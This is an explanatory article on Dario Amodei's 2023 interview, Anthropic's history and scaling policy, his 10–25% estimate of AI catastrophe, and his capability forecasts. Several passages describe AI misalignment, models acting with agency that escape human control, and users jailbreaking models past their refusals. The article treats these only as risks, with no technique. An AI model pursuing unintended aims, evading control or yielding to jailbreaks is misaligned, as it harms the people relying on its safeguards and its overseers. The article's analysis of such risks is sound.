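# Dario Amodei's 2023 interview on The Logan Bartlett Show and the 10–25% estimate of AI catastrophe

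## The interview, the founding of Anthropic and competition among AI labs

Dario Amodei is chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of AI models. In 2023 he gave an interview to Logan Bartlett, who invests in software companies for the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures. The Logan Bartlett Show released the interview, which lasts 1 hour and 49 minutes, on 6 October 2023 as its 82nd episode, *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*. Near the end, Amodei put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%. Newcomer quoted the figure in *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* eleven days after the episode's release.

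The chapter on the probability of catastrophe takes up less than three minutes of the recording. The chapter on joining OpenAI, where Amodei had worked before, lasts thirteen minutes, and the one on predictions for 2024 lasts twelve. Other chapters cover Anthropic's early days, its investors, advice for people who build products on AI, bias, Amodei's testimony to Congress, open-source models, and why he dislikes the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, a loose name for AI that matches people across most mental work). The chapter titles show only which subjects were discussed. The closest record of Amodei's views on most of them is a July 2023 conversation with the journalist Jeremy Kahn, which Fortune published ten days before the episode as *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023).

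Amodei came to AI from biology. He holds a Princeton doctorate in biophysics and previously worked at Baidu, Google and OpenAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's interview with him and his sister, Anthropic's president, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he changed fields in 2014, after progress in AI convinced him that it would become the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments, including for diseases that had affected him and his family. By 2016 he was also working on AI's risks and, by his own account, wondering whether to work in the field at all.

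### Scaling and safety at OpenAI

At OpenAI Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that learn by predicting the next word of a text. The two models were evidence for scaling, the practice of improving AI models by training them with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. In January 2020 Amodei and several colleagues published what they called scaling laws, having found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as each of the three inputs grows. A lab can therefore use small models to estimate how well a much larger one will predict.

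The curve does not predict how people will use the model or what aims the model will pursue. These unknowns correspond to two dangers that come up throughout Amodei's interviews, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that people, organisations or states do with a working AI system. Amodei's example to Kahn was a model with enough knowledge of biology to help someone with bad intentions. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Amodei expected it to become serious once models could act, on the internet or through a robot, because they might then be hard to stop.

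Bartlett's chapter at 14:31 is titled "Are scaling and AI safety intertwined?" Amodei's years at OpenAI show why he might think they are. In 2017 one of his teams was testing a way to train AI systems on human preferences, in which people compared pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and the system learned from their choices. The team started by teaching a simulated figure to do backflips. To get past toy problems, Amodei wanted a model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. The first GPT was too weak for that, so the team needed a bigger model for its safety research.

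The journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei urged OpenAI to scale its language model as fast as possible but not to release it immediately, so that careful people would have the strongest model, and time to work on it, before careless ones caught up. Another argument then common at the company concerned "hardware overhang". If developers held back while the world's stock of chips grew, the argument went, someone could later scale up very suddenly, which would be more dangerous than scaling up gradually. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic who quotes Hao's book at length in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025), replies that the stock of chips depends partly on developers, because buying more chips makes Nvidia produce more. That seems right, but it weakens the overhang argument without refuting it, since chips have other buyers.

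### Two accounts of leaving OpenAI

Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021. When Kahn asked him why, he said the group believed, more strongly than most people at OpenAI, that models would keep improving with more computing power, with "almost no end to this". They also believed that scaling would not give a model its values and that alignment work had to supply them. He said they trusted each other and wanted to work together. He criticised no one, either in this answer or in an earlier remark that Matuschak transcribes in *Anthropic AI*. In that remark, he said the group had been making a "focused bet" on scaling plus safety inside a larger organisation and wanted a whole organisation to make it.

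In June 2026 Amodei gave a different answer to Emily Chang of Bloomberg, in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He told her there had been disagreements over safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", and people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said it is very hard to stay when you feel that you cannot trust someone, that their values are not what they claim, and that they are not honest. He spoke of "disturbing patterns of behavior".

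In 2023 Amodei gave the difference over safety as the whole explanation for the split, but in 2026 he said it would not have been enough by itself. Both accounts can be true, and Hao's reporting suggests that the distrust was there from the start. Before the split, several of the group, including Amodei, took concerns about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to individual board members. They believed Altman had settled the Microsoft investment deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance while letting dissenters think they still had a say. Amodei and his sister described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". So the main change between the two interviews was how much Amodei was willing to say in public. He also had more reason to say it by 2026, when the companies were competing for the same customers and he was content to "see who wins in the market".

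Hao also writes that Amodei wanted greater control over how AI developed, a motive that appears in neither account. If the scaling laws held, training a leading model would keep getting more expensive, so a group that meant to compete had to leave soon. One of those who left with Amodei told Hao that they were "on a clock".

### Amazon and FTX

The rising price explains much about Anthropic's investors. Amazon had announced its investment less than two weeks before the episode came out, yet Bartlett's chapter on it lasts fifteen seconds, compared with a minute and a half for the chapter on FTX. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, bought a stake in Anthropic and then collapsed in November 2022. The fraud trial of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had opened three days before the episode appeared.

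The two investors backed Anthropic at different stages. Ellen writes that the early funding rounds drew on billionaires allied with the AI safety community, and that Anthropic's leaders then turned to investors outside it. They needed to because of how much Anthropic planned to spend. According to a pitch to investors that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available and expected to spend a billion dollars on it over eighteen months. Training it would take on the order of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on clusters with tens of thousands of specialised chips. Amazon eventually invested a total of $8 billion, according to Ellen. It also helped Anthropic reach customers. Amodei told Kahn that businesses could run Claude on Amazon's cloud service without Anthropic's involvement, which would keep their data as secure as anything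 else they stored there.

In 2026, Chang asked Amodei whether backers of this size leave a company free to follow its own judgement. He answered that he had kept arguing for controls on chip exports to China after signing partnerships with firms that disliked the idea. That is some evidence that he speaks independently of them, but it does not show whether Anthropic is independent in how fast it builds, because the investors' interests and the company's plans agree on that.

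### Why a lab that fears the technology builds it

Amodei gave the fullest statement of his reasoning in November 2026, presenting it as the theory that led to Anthropic's founding. He starts from the premise that a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, so the technology will arrive even if one careful company stays out.

He then argues that the size of the danger depends on how AI developers act, and so it matters who they are. He thinks it is wrong to talk, as people sometimes do, as though building AI were like rolling "grim cosmic dice". Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developers install and how they test them. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks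 wrong.

The last step is to influence other companies, through a process Amodei calls a "race to the top". Rivals can copy a safety technique once Anthropic has published it. Amodei also says that he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made the difference, and that after a few such messages those companies nearly always take an interest in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. He told Chang that once most of the industry does the right thing, the remaining companies look bad and grudgingly follow.

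The conclusion is that total risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. Nobody can observe that alternative, and the claim requires more than showing that Anthropic behaves better than its rivals. A careful company could still raise total risk if speeding up its rivals adds more risk than its good example removes. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

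### Pausing, the Responsible Scaling Policy and open-source models

Bartlett's chapter on whether to pause AI progress runs for two minutes. Half a year earlier, an open letter had called on labs to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. Anthropic rejected a general pause but promised a conditional one in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued on 19 September 2023, 17 days before the episode. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains how the original policy worked. Anthropic defined levels of capability and, for each, the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. If a model was about to reach a level and the protections were not ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

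The policy was also meant to further the race to the top. Time reported that Amodei hoped it would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually lead to binding regulation. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just become a trustee of the body that elects part of Anthropic's board, thought such policies made a timely pause more likely but warned that they could not replace regulation. Oliver Habryka objected that the name assumes a company can scale responsibly and that scaling is the normal thing to do.

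In November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not get there first and that the benefits are large, and he said he believed people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He did, however, now want the field to slow down.

Open-source models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, complicate this approach. A company can monitor, patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't do this with copies on other people's machines. Amodei told Kahn in July 2023 that open source was very good for science and that he strongly supported it for small models, up to about the level of the best models at the time. He feared that in two or three years the stakes might be too high to keep open-source models safe. He asked for careful thought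 about the implications, not a ban. The same concern applies to his own strategy, since a promise to hold back a dangerous model does little good once people can download a comparable one for free.

### Does a further competitor speed up the race?

Ellen answers yes and argues the case in detail, while acknowledging that it is "not a balanced analysis". The argument begins before Anthropic existed. When OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 in June 2020, researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta asked their employers for the resources to build something similar. Google's executives did not commit until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Meta's leaders turned their researchers down. According to Hao's reporting, no Chinese company would have funded such an expensive project before ChatGPT had shown that it could make money. Ellen concludes that large language models were not bound to arrive nearly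 as soon as they did. Amodei's circle scaled up the models and published much of the method, and Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

Much of this evidence is more about what Amodei did at OpenAI than about the decision to found a rival. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost two years after he left. If anything, Hao's account helps defend that decision, since it describes interest in large models spreading among the big labs' own researchers by 2021. Anthropic was joining a field that was already moving toward such models. Ellen's case against Anthropic itself rests on what the company later sold. In July 2023 Claude could take in 100,000 tokens of text at once, about 75,000 words, when ChatGPT could take in about 33,000 tokens. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate a web browser, ahead of its competitors.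 Ellen concedes that these were not major advances and that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI with its releases.

In a March 2023 statement that Ellen quotes, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish work that makes models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It had finished training the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

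The best single piece of evidence on Anthropic's side is that it had a strong chatbot months before ChatGPT appeared and let a rival have the first great success with the public. But its restraint was relative to what others had released, and it ended when they caught up. It also depended on Anthropic staying at or behind the public frontier. In June 2026 Amodei told Chang "We're very far ahead right now on model quality", and described the lead as useful because it let Anthropic pull the others along.

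By then he could also point to costly choices. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from public release because it could help hackers, and according to the summary published with Chang's interview, he said this had hurt the company commercially. Cutting off access from China had cost several hundred million dollars. These decisions limit misuse but do much less to slow AI development, because a model can accelerate that development without being released. Amodei told Chang that Anthropic was using Claude to help develop its next models and that this produced "a lot of acceleration".

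The history of the Responsible Scaling Policy is stronger evidence against him. The 2023 promise applied regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, in February 2026, and has not restored it in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that this is a collective action problem, because if one developer paused while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

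Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. It still promises to follow the recommendations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same, and it has taken on new duties to publish risk reports, with outside review in some cases. But a critic in 2021 would have predicted Anthropic's reasoning, since a company that enters a race in order to change it finds that competition limits what it can promise. However, GovAI notes that policies of this type have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. These laws bind competitors, which Anthropic's example could not do, and they are the strongest evidence that its influence reached beyond its own models.

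Criticism grew sharper as the models improved. The Future of Life Institute had interviewed the Amodei siblings sympathetically in Anthropic's first years, but in November 2026 it condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build its own successors (Techkoll, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). In his essay of the same month, Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", which the institute also feared. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In 2019, Amodei had similarly wanted OpenAI to scale its next language model as fast as possible but hold back its release.

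## What the 10–25% estimate covers

In the October 2023 interview, Amodei estimated a 10% to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations published by the AI risk campaign group ControlAI, gives the full sentence. In it, Amodei says the chance "might be somewhere between" the two figures, so he did not present the estimate as precise.

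Amodei's estimate covers more than human extinction. An engineered plague that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe for civilization, but most of humanity would survive. Within weeks, some press coverage was ignoring this distinction. NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) reported a one-in-four chance of AI "wiping out humanity", which gives only the top of the range and replaces catastrophe with extinction.

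The Logan Bartlett Show's chapter list also separates extinction from the estimate. The chapter "Will AI destroy humanity?" starts at 59:25 and lasts 35 seconds. "Probability of AI Catastrophe" starts almost 39 minutes later, at 1:38:03, and is followed at 1:40:52 by "Misuse of AI", which lasts nearly four minutes. Amodei's estimate covered more than a machine turning on its makers, which is probably what people picture if they hear only that the head of an AI company sees a 25% chance of doom.

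### The routes to catastrophe

IBTimes UK quoted Amodei as listing "something going wrong with the model itself", "people or organisations or nation states misusing the model", and the model "inducing conflict among them" as risks to consider. This may not be his whole list. It does not include the risk that society cannot cope with AI even when the models work as intended and nobody sets out to do harm. Amodei raised a similar worry in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he called it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough to handle the power that AI will bring. However, the essay does not establish whether he included this risk in his 2023 estimate.

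His remark about the other 75–90% is more helpful. In those cases, he said, "this technology is developed and everything goes fine". The Blaze's *Google invests $2 billion in AI company* quotes him introducing this with "That means", as a subtraction from 100%, while IBTimes UK has "I do believe", which sounds more like a separate judgement. In either version, if everything goes fine in all the remaining cases, the 10–25% must include every route to catastrophe, even any that the newspapers left out. The chance that Amodei gave to AI escaping human control must therefore be smaller than this total, by an unknown amount.

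The split into two outcomes also leaves out the cases in between. AI might put a large part of the workforce permanently out of work, or help one government oppress its people for generations. Few would call either outcome fine, but neither is clearly a civilization-scale catastrophe. Amodei probably wasn't trying to classify such cases in a spoken answer. His idea of a good outcome was ambitious, though. He said that if people could avoid the downsides, AI could cure cancer, extend human lifespan and solve mental illness.

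Amodei had described the dangers more fully three months earlier, when Jeremy Kahn asked him about existential risk at a Fortune conference in July 2023. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that he sorted them by time frame. The short-term risks were existing problems such as bias and misinformation. These are too small to account for much of the 10–25% estimate, which concerns civilization-wide catastrophe, unless they make one of the larger dangers worse.

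The medium-term risks are those of misuse. Amodei expected that in a couple of years models would be good enough at science, engineering and biology to let people do "very bad things" they could not have done otherwise. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes an example he gave a Senate subcommittee that same month. Some of the steps in making a biological weapon can't be found in textbooks or through search engines, so a would-be attacker gets stuck. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts to see how much a language model could help. Amodei testified that the tools of 2023 could supply some of the missing steps, though incompletely, and that a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that tools two or three years later would supply them all.

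Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users find jailbreaks, which are phrasings that get around the refusal. ControlAI quotes Amodei as saying in July 2023 that people jailbroke Claude and its rivals every day, and that in two or three years "a jailbreak could be life or death". A jailbroken model does what its user wants, so the danger grows with the model's knowledge even if alignment research goes well.

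The long-term risks come from the model itself and depend on its ability to act, which Amodei called agency. A model without agency needs a person to carry out whatever it writes, and that person can decline. Amodei placed existential risk at the extreme end of this category and told the audience not to "freak out" about it, because it was not going to happen tomorrow. He already considered it possible in 2017, when he said in a remark ControlAI also quotes that he knew of nothing that ruled out AGI destroying humanity.

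Conflict is not a separate category in the July scheme. Unlike the other two risks, it could start without a faulty model or a malicious user. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI might attack while it still can. Amodei's few quoted words on conflict do not show whether he had this in mind.

### How separate risks combine

Amodei gave no breakdown of the total in the remarks that the press quoted. An invented example shows how such a total works. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 8% from misalignment, 6% from misuse and 5% from conflict, and that these risks are independent, so that one catastrophe makes the others neither more nor less likely. Civilization comes through only if it escapes all of them, and the chance that it does not is

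1 − 0.92 × 0.94 × 0.95 ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

Adding the risks gives 19%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts futures in which more than one disaster occurs.

Independence is a convenient assumption but probably wrong. A race between companies or states would leave less time to test models, weaken the safeguards against misuse and make war more likely. If the dangers tend to occur together, the total is below 18%. The same three estimates could give a total as low as 8%, if misuse and conflict cause catastrophes only in futures where misalignment also does, or as high as 19%, if the disasters never coincide.

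Amodei's range is compatible with different breakdowns of the risk, and the breakdown matters for deciding what to do. In this example, solving misalignment completely would leave a risk of 1 − 0.94 × 0.95, or about 11%, more than half of the original risk. If most of the risk came from misalignment instead, solving it would remove most of the danger.

### What the estimate leaves open

A probability estimate depends on what the speaker assumes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 25% if someone builds powerful AI, and that there is an 80% chance that someone does. The risk from powerful AI is then 0.25 × 0.80, or 20%. If weaker AI caused a catastrophe in 5% of the remaining cases, that would add one percentage point. Two people can therefore agree on all these probabilities and still quote different numbers if only one of them assumes that powerful AI will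 be built.

Amodei did not say whether his estimate assumed that powerful AI would be developed. His figures for catastrophe and for "this technology is developed and everything goes fine" add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a future in which nobody develops it. He therefore either assumed that powerful AI would arrive or thought it close to certain. Given his confidence in scaling, the distinction made little difference to his number. But a listener who thinks that powerful AI may be a century away would have to scale the number down before using it.

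He also gave no time span in the sentence that the press quoted. Elon Musk gave one in March 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him about the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity. Musk answered "20% likely, maybe 10%", and said five to ten years when Cruz asked for a timeframe. The time span can change the figure a lot. A steady risk of 1% a year comes to about 10% over ten years, 25% over twenty-nine years and 63% over a hundred. Someone who believed in that steady risk but had no particular time span in mind could therefore give the same 10–25% range as Amodei.

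Estimates also depend on how severe an outcome must be to count. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives two estimates that alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in 2023. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built at 20%, and the chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period at 46%. The second estimate is more than double the first, though only the event differs. Amodei's phrase falls somewhere within this range of outcomes. It does not require most people to die, and it does not specify whether the damage has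 to be permanent.

The width of the range has two possible explanations. Amodei may have had one event in mind and been unsure how likely it was, which is the natural reading of "might be somewhere between". In that case the figures can be averaged, and someone who finds 10% and 25% equally believable should bet as if the chance were 17.5%. Alternatively, he may have used the lower figure for a stricter idea of catastrophe and the higher one for a looser idea, in which case an average would describe neither. His July answer slightly favours the first reading. He told Kahn that his guess was that things would go really well but that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%", that they would go wrong. Someone working from two definitions would be unlikely to describe the event so loosely. His loose wording is also a reason not to treat the step from 20% to 25% as a change of mind.

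An estimate can also be someone's own impression or a figure adjusted for what other people think. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in June 2024 that he thought the existential risk was above 50%, but that he did not say so because others thought it was lower. Axios lists him at 10% to 20%. Amodei called his estimate "my chance", which sounds like his own impression, but he was not addressing this distinction.

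### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In 2023, the AI Impacts project asked AI researchers for the probability that, within 100 years, advances in AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 14.4% because a minority gave much higher answers.

So the mean lies inside Amodei's range, and the bottom of his range is twice the median. But he may not have been more worried than the typical researcher, because the two estimates measure different things. The survey covered only outcomes that humanity could not undo, within 100 years. His phrase can include disasters from which humanity recovers, and he set no time limit. The survey's respondents also had to allow for the possibility that powerful AI never arrives, which his figures seem to exclude. Each of these differences would make his number higher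 than theirs even if they agreed on every underlying fact. It is impossible to say how much of the gap these differences explain without asking him the survey's question.

An earlier survey, from 2022, came closer to Amodei's estimate. If Anyone Builds It reports that 48% of 738 respondents from two leading academic AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance, the low end of Amodei's range, to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The phrase "extremely bad" is closer to his wording than permanent disempowerment is, although the example of extinction may have led some respondents to count only more severe outcomes.

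### Whether to quote a p(doom) at all

People informally call such a figure a p(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear reasoning, and reached a wider public in 2023. Critics object that it is ambiguous in the same ways as Amodei's estimate, and that quoting a p(doom) mostly signals membership of a group that takes AI risk seriously.

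They can also point out that nobody has much to base a figure on, because there are no past cases of powerful AI ending or sparing civilizations. Published estimates range from 99.99%, given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to Yann LeCun's view in Axios that any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A range of 10–25% looks rather confident next to the answer that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave in 2011. He said the chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI was maybe 5% and maybe 50%, and that he did not think anybody had a good estimate.

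Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the danger is very great, object instead that a single probability is defeatist because it hides what people could do about the danger. One person may give a high figure because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. If the public hears only the first meaning, it may give up, which would make a catastrophe more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer several probabilities, each for a different response by society. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave an estimate of this kind in July 2023, when he said that extinction would be more likely than not without much international coordination.

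Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, expects the opposite effect. In June 2025 he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but said he was optimistic, because a high p(doom) would at some point unite humanity in preventing catastrophe. Both effects are plausible. Which one is stronger depends on whether the audience believes that anything can be done, and a percentage alone does not show whether it can.

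Amodei's position as a chief executive also raises doubts about his motives. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) cites critics who say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the dangers of their products to raise their valuations and bring about regulation that favours incumbents. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the estimate is too high. The head of an AI company also has reasons to play down danger, and Amodei's figure was lower than those of several researchers who don't run AI companies.

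The best reason to state a number is that a phrase like "serious risk" is too vague. One person may mean 1% and another 50%, and they will not discover that they disagree. A number also lets people ask what risk is acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares, who dislike p(doom), say that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. Newcomer took the more relaxed view that, on Amodei's own figures, the most likely future was probably a boring one. Both readings are arithmetically sound, but they differ on how much danger people should tolerate. A vaguer statement would have hidden that disagreement and given critics less to hold Amodei to. ControlAI complained in October 2023 that companies which saw a chance of their products killing everyone were "calling the shots" on regulation.

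Most of the objections are weaker when a speaker explains how they reached their estimate. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, reached about 20% in 2023 from several inputs, including a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a chance of more than 50% that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else as well, and a reader can ask him what. Amodei named an event and some routes to it, which is more than many people offer with their p(doom), but he gave no inputs that a reader could check. When Jim VandeHei of Axios asked him for his p(doom) in September 2025, he answered "I really hate that term", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports, but still gave a figure of 25%.

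## Amodei's timelines and how they turned out

Amodei put no date on a possible catastrophe, but he did predict when models would reach particular abilities. The Logan Bartlett Show advertised the October 2023 episode as containing "detailed predictions on the AI industry for 2024, 2025, and beyond". Amodei also gave forecasts, with his reasons, in two other conversations that year. One was an August interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. The other was *Improving AI* (2023), a conversation with the investor Anjney Midha that came out eleven days before the episode.

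### From scaling to dates

Patel asked Amodei whether he could tell in advance how good a model's predictions had to be before a given ability appeared. Amodei said this was much harder than forecasting the prediction error, which researchers call the loss. Researchers could sometimes forecast the loss to several significant figures, but he had not known when models would learn arithmetic or start to write code. He compared the problem to predicting the weather on a particular day, which is harder than predicting averages.

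Abilities appear suddenly partly because of how people measure them. Amodei said that the probability a model gives to the right answer to a sum climbs from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, long before the model gets the sum right. Anyone who only marks answers right or wrong sees no progress and then a jump. Success on long tasks can also rise suddenly. If a model must get all ten steps of a hypothetical task right, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts at 50% reliability per step, about once in three at 90%, and about nine times in ten at 99%.

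Amodei therefore forecast the models' general capability from the resources companies would put into them. He told Midha that the most expensive models of 2023 cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. He expected models costing about $1 billion in 2024, and several billion or perhaps $10 billion in 2025. Chips and algorithms were improving as well. He thought the models would not become too expensive to run, because a developer with *n* times the computing power should make the model only √*n* times as large and train it on √*n* times as much data. With a hundred times the computing power, for example, the model would be ten times as large.

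This reasoning is weakest where it moves from loss to abilities a person would recognise, since no point on the loss curve corresponds to an educated human. Amodei made that connection by comparing successive models to people at successive stages of education, a comparison he repeated in 2024 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. It is an impression of a trend, and he did not claim much precision for it. He told Patel that he distrusted exact mathematical forecasts of AI's development and that the loss curves were already starting to bend. But he suspected that the last small gains might matter most, like the difference between a physics paper by Einstein and one by another physicist.

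Amodei also said he might be wrong if developers ran out of data or computing power, though he would not have bet on either. If a much larger model in 2024 was no better than its predecessors, he would blame training models to predict the next word. The words that matter most in a difficult program are rare, so this training might give them too little weight. Developers would then need reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal.

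### What surprised him, and why he dislikes "AGI"

Bartlett spent more than seven minutes on what had surprised Amodei about AI. Amodei told Patel that he had been surprised by how well scaling worked, although he was one of its best-known advocates. In 2020 he thought GPT-3 had largely grasped the essence of language, and he wondered whether reinforcement learning would now be a better use of computing power than more scaling, but scaling kept working better than he had expected. He told Midha he had also been surprised that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs. Python made up only 0.1% to 1% of its training text, and nobody had tried to collect more.

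Another surprise helps explain his objection to the term AGI. Amodei found that the models of 2023 did not fit a diagram once popular among people who worried about AI. The diagram places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a long scale of intelligence, which implies that a machine would pass from one to the other very quickly. But the models could write a page without the letter E, perhaps better than any person, yet made "really dumb mistakes" in fairly simple mathematical proofs. He concluded that the human range is wide and that a model enters it at different times for different skills.

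If so, "AGI" does not refer to a single moment. When Patel asked when AI would reach roughly human level, Amodei said it depended on the threshold. A model might pass for an educated person before it could take over AI research, change the economy or threaten humanity's existence. In a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed by The Singju Post, he called the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" "totally meaningless" and compared them to marketing terms.

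Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI", and his January 2026 essay defines it through a list of abilities. Such a system can do anything a person can do remotely at a computer, more skillfully than the most capable humans, and can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly scoring of AI forecasts, Jessica Taylor likewise finds "AGI" less and less useful and wants forecasters to say what they expect to observe. This objection to "AGI" seems right, and it also makes Amodei's own forecasts easier to fault.

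### Forecasts of capability

Amodei's central forecast in 2023 was that in two or three years, between August 2025 and August 2026, a model could seem "basically like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. He said only that this "could happen", and that the main thing that might prevent it was a safety slowdown, either chosen by companies or imposed by governments. No general slowdown came in that period.

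This forecast came true on any ordinary reading, although Amodei never specified a formal test. Models went far beyond it in mathematics, where he had called those of 2023 beginners. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

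Amodei was less accurate about how progress would happen. He told Patel in 2023 that teaching models to carry out long tasks would need reinforcement learning but not much additional computing power. By early 2026, when they spoke again in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*, reinforcement learning had become a second kind of training for companies to scale. Amodei said that scores on many kinds of task rose with the logarithm of training time. On such a curve, each gain of the same size requires multiplying the training by the same factor, so reinforcement learning probably needed substantial computing power. His broader claim that scaling would continue held up, but with help from reinforcement learning, which he had named as a fallback in case next-word prediction failed.

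In the 2026 interview, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", from the level of a smart high school student to a smart college student and then to the beginnings of PhD-level and professional work. He had not foreseen that programming would advance faster than other areas. His account is fair about the direction of progress, but the margin is generous, because an error of two years either way stretches "two or three years" to anything from immediately to five years.

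His best-known miss is his March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. Taylor judged this "false in the relevant sense" as of September 2025, adding that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. When Patel asked about the prediction, Amodei said that it had come true at Anthropic and at some of its customers, and that people had misunderstood him. Writing 90% of the lines is much less than doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, which include testing features and setting up computing clusters, and even doing 90% of the tasks would not necessarily mean that companies want 90% fewer engineers.

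The distinction is a good reply to people who took the forecast to be about jobs. But "the code" would not normally mean only the code at Anthropic and some of its customers. Amodei made the forecast about programming in general but defended it for the places where adoption was fastest.

Taylor also lists a much bolder forecast that Anthropic made in 2025. The company expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called this very unlikely, but said AI at least that capable was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei was asked about his similar forecast and said he didn't think it would turn out to be "that far off", according to the transcript in A Letter a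 Day.

The Remote Labor Index is a useful check because it gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, roughly sixteen times as high, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Still, an agent that falls short on most freelance projects does not outdo the best humans at everything they can do on a computer. A proof of VP ≠ VNP arguably meets the Nobel standard in mathematics, but the forecast covers most disciplines. With a few months left, the forecast looks likely to miss its date as Anthropic defined it, though perhaps not by much.

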